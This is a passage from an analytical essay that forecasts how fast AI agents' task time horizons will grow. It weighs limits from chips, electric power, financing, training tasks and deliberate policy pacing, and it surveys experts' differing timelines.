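| 1 | within a factor of 1.4, or 8 months | within a factor of 4, or 14 months |
| 2 | within a factor of 1.6, or 11 months | within a factor of 8, or 22 months |
| 5 | within a factor of 2.1, or 18 months | within a factor of 49, or 39 months |

The second column is only a rough guide, because none of the 53 technologies improved as fast as time horizons. The true ranges in both columns are probably wider, since good years tended to follow good years, which roughly doubled the squared errors. Still, the table shows that a fast trend can be almost useless for predicting the level five years ahead and yet predict when a given level will be reached to within a few years.

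METR's first forecast fits this pattern. If the 50-minute horizon of March 2025 had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about six hours in November 2026. METR measured 27 hours, 4.5 times as long. That is a large error, but an error of this size is ordinary for a forecast based on such a short record.

The tests also help in deciding whether to extend the seven-month trend since 2019 or the faster one since 2024. Farmer and Lafond got smaller errors as they used more years of data, up to the 16 they tried in their main comparison. This favors keeping the slower years, though the new methods that arrived in 2024 are a reason to give those years less weight.

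Farmer and Lafond's results may be too encouraging for a technology whose future is unknown, because they started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no clear improvement over their full records. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Nobody can apply that filter to AI agents yet.

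## What could slow or stop the trend?

Slower growth in computing power is the most likely cause of a slowdown, and it will probably begin between 2028 and 2030. It would not stop the trend, but if compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to between 4.7 and 5.9 months.

### Chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since NVIDIA had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

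The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute. Anthropic has since agreed to rent an entire data centre from a rival, xAI.

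If the two companies' computing capacity keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.6-fold, its most recent yearly rate, their share will rise by about 54% a year, and they will own or rent every AI chip in the world by late 2029 or mid-2030. Their growth must therefore slow before then unless chipmakers expand production faster.

Chipmakers can't expand production quickly. Epoch AI found that the shortage in 2025 was in memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit. A new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors then wait longer to see whether one expansion has paid off before funding the next. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar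 cluster would arrive around 2035, five years later than the trend implies.

Longer lead times have not caused a slowdown so far. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the estimate, and by November 2026 Epoch AI put the rate at threefold. Newer chips also run agents more efficiently, so measuring chip sales alone underestimates how much work agents can do. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

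Demand may still exceed that capacity. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects a compute shortage soon for agents that process very long texts, which would raise the price of using the best models. Long runs, which the longest time horizons depend on, would be affected most.

### Electric power

AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Because hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, power must grow about 1.8-fold a year (2.5/1.4) for computing capacity to grow 2.5-fold. Power capacity would then rise from 30 gigawatts to about 170 by the end of 2028 and almost 550 by the end of 2030, more than the roughly 480 gigawatts the whole United States uses on average today.

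Forecasts for the power industry are far lower than this. *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from the electricity research institute EPRI, projects that American data centres of all kinds will use between 9% and 17% of the country's electricity by 2030, up from 4–5%. Even 17% of today's consumption is only about 80 gigawatts. Other countries will build data centres too, but 2.5-fold growth could hardly last until 2030 unless chip efficiency improved much faster.

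Before then, power is more likely to delay individual sites than to hold back the industry. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it to them. Builders have found ways round this, and the record for the largest AI data centre by power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. Developers could also split one training run across many sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run spread over about a dozen.

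### Money

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for much of the world's AI compute. Their capital spending is growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their businesses is growing about 23%. Epoch AI calculated that at these rates, spending would exceed cash around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* notes that Alphabet had already raised $85 billion by selling shares.

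Outside investors have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was under $9 billion. Most of this debt has a guarantor. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying, and Google does the same for the data centres. Lenders also provided $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, but charged 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on compute in the near term.

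The guarantees make borrowing easier, but they also concentrate the risk. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, the few companies that gave them would lose sales and also owe money on their customers' debts.

In a few years, the money to keep expanding compute at this rate becomes harder to find. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute each year requires quadrupling world supply each year. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, so spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029, or roughly 6% of the world's output. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy.

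Financial analysts expect capital spending by the large cloud companies to level off after 2027. The consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year from then until 2030. If that is right, growth in the computing power bought each year will slow sharply in 2028, though better chips alone would still raise it by about half annually. The consensus may well be too low, since analysts rarely forecast several more years of very rapid growth.

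### Training data and practice tasks

Running out of text looks like a more distant problem. IFP, a think tank, considers training data unlikely to be a meaningful bottleneck before 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from 2024, estimated that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is roughly 400 times the size of the largest run Epoch AI knows of, which trained xAI's Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

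Tasks for reinforcement learning could run short sooner, though nobody has published a good estimate of the supply. As agents improve, developers need longer tasks, which are more expensive to write and check.

Training agents on longer tasks also takes longer. Suppose an agent works five times as fast as a person and training requires 1,000 adjustments, each made after a round of attempts. With one-hour tasks, a round takes 12 minutes and the training takes about eight days. With tasks that take a person a working month, a round takes 33 hours and the same training takes almost four years. More chips would allow more attempts per round but wouldn't shorten each round.

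Developers can avoid most of this wait by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, scoring the parts of a long task separately, or training on short tasks and hoping the skills carry over to long ones. Training on short tasks has evidently worked so far, because time horizons have kept growing. If it stopped working, they could level off even with plenty of chips.

### How much would slower compute growth matter?

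Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, and the time horizon follows effective compute, the product of the two. The number of times effective compute doubles each year is

log₂ 4.5 + log₂ 3 = 2.17 + 1.58 = 3.75.

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months at this pace, each doubling of effective compute brings about 0.89 doublings of the horizon. Now let compute growth fall to 2.5-fold, the recent rate for chip sales. Effective compute then doubles log₂ 2.5 + log₂ 3 = 2.91 times a year, and the horizon's doubling time becomes

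3.6 × 3.75/2.91 = about 4.7 months.

This assumes that algorithms improve as fast as before, which is optimistic, because a chip shortage also means fewer experiments. In the extreme case, growth in experiment compute drives all algorithmic progress, so the two slow down by the same proportion. The doubling time is then 3.6 × 2.17/1.32, or about 5.9 months.

| Yearly growth in compute | Algorithms keep their pace | Half of algorithmic progress depends on compute | All of it depends on compute |
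| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 times | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 2.5 times | 4.7 months | 5.2 months | 5.9 months |
| 1.5 times | 6.2 months | 8.5 months | 13 months |
| None | 8.5 months | 17 months | No more doublings |

The third row shows roughly what would happen if spending stayed flat, once that had taken full effect. Most plausible slowdowns would therefore still leave horizons doubling at least once a year. For example, a doubling time of 5.9 months would delay a horizon of one working month by only six months, from September 2027 to March 2028.

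Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the extreme assumption of the last column. In their model, algorithmic efficiency *A* grows according to

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*,

where *E* is the compute spent on experiments. The number *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing by *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. That rate can stay constant only if *A*^*β* grows as fast as *E*^*λ*, so in the long run the growth rate of algorithms is *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experiment compute. If training compute and experiment compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of effective compute.

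They also need to link effective compute to the horizon. Since both compute and horizons grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they infer a power law, in which each doubling of effective compute lengthens the horizon by the same factor. They tested this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. But the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

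Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, agents reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer for higher milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown starts. If the levelling-off in the larger models is real, the delay for even a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

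Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. A large supply of AI researchers could make a big difference, but the model excludes this possibility by assuming that compute, never labour, limits research.

The results of 2026 are evidence against horizons growing in strict proportion to compute. The doubling time fell from 196 days to about 109, which under strict proportionality would have required compute to grow about 15-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. Nothing suggests that compute grew that fast. Even at Anthropic, where spending grew fourfold a year, better chips would bring the growth in compute to perhaps sixfold. Reinforcement learning and AI's help with research are better explanations for the faster pace.

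The forecast dates are also outdated because, in the model, a slowdown can delay only the milestones that agents have not reached when it begins. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would pass one month in 2027, before compute growth is expected to slow, and reach one working year (about 2,000 hours) in October 2028. If the doubling time lengthened to 5.9 months at the start of 2028, the horizon would reach one working year in March 2029, less than six months later.

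The model may still predict future progress correctly. If the early, low-compute gains from reinforcement learning are over and research comes to depend more on large experiments, progress could become more closely tied to compute than it was in 2025 and 2026.

### Deliberate pacing

Developers or governments could also slow progress on purpose. This could happen at any time because it depends on a decision, and how much progress slowed would depend on what the rules restrict.

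A limit on training compute would leave much of the progress unrestricted. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not have affected most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A limit on pretraining loss, which OpenAI has proposed, would also restrict gains from better algorithms, but Ivanov estimates that it would at most halve the pace. That would lengthen a 3.6-month doubling time to 7.2 months, close to the doubling time METR first reported.

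Governments could restrict the use of models as well as their training. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests a tax on running powerful AI systems, starting once models reached a certain level of capability, to control how fast AI displaces workers. The rates would change as evidence came in. The tax would not directly stop a company from training a better model, but it would reduce the revenue that pays for new chips. If it applied to a developer's internal use, it would also raise the cost of using thousands of agents for research.

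Any such rule is hard to sustain if it covers only some developers, since the others can overtake them. Control over chips reduces this problem. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main alternative to NVIDIA, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. American export controls are a large part of the reason. They show that a government can limit particular developers' compute for years, although Chinese open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the frontier.

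### Who expects a slowdown?

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Individual forecasters are more definite but disagree widely.

The AI Futures Project leans towards acceleration and shortened its forecasts in late 2026 after METR's assessment of Anthropic. A setting in the December 2025 version of its model determines how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. A reader who tried the model called this setting crucial in a comment to titotal, a critic of the model.

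Suppose the horizon's next doubling, from 27 to 54 hours, takes 3.6 months. If every doubling takes equally long, ten of them take three years and bring the horizon to about 14 working years. The ten would take under two years if each took 10% less time than the one before, and almost five if each took 10% more.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his timeline for AI progress in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

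Other close observers of the field expect a longer wait. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would become better than any human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, a rapid loop of AI improving AI. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted even slower progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. The panel answered in April and May, before much of the year's AI progress in mathematics. The criterion is also hard to satisfy, because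 lagging in a single occupation would delay the date.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organisations to determine how fast AI's effects arrive, and they see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their view is therefore consistent with the trend on METR's chart continuing while offices, hospitals and governments change slowly.

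Some of the disagreement arises because people are asking about different things, such as AI's ability to do research, its ability to do every office job or its effects on society. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that much of it remains even when people share the same definitions and information. The most important dispute is whether AI that excels at checkable work will soon be as good at open-ended work, especially deciding which research to do. Patel's argument from mathematics depends on this being true, which Kapoor and colleagues doubt.

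The same premise determines how much a shortage of chips would matter. If compute growth fell from 4.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve about 1.5 times as fast to keep horizons doubling every 3.6 months, or 1.9 times as fast if half of their progress depended on compute. AI systems with good research judgement might achieve that because they could learn more from each experiment. If AI only writes code and runs experiments that people choose, limits on chips and human attention will both slow the trend.

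Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that the longer forecasts need revising: agents completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Agents have already completed a few projects of that length, such as the C compiler that Cotra described, but only with precise specifications.
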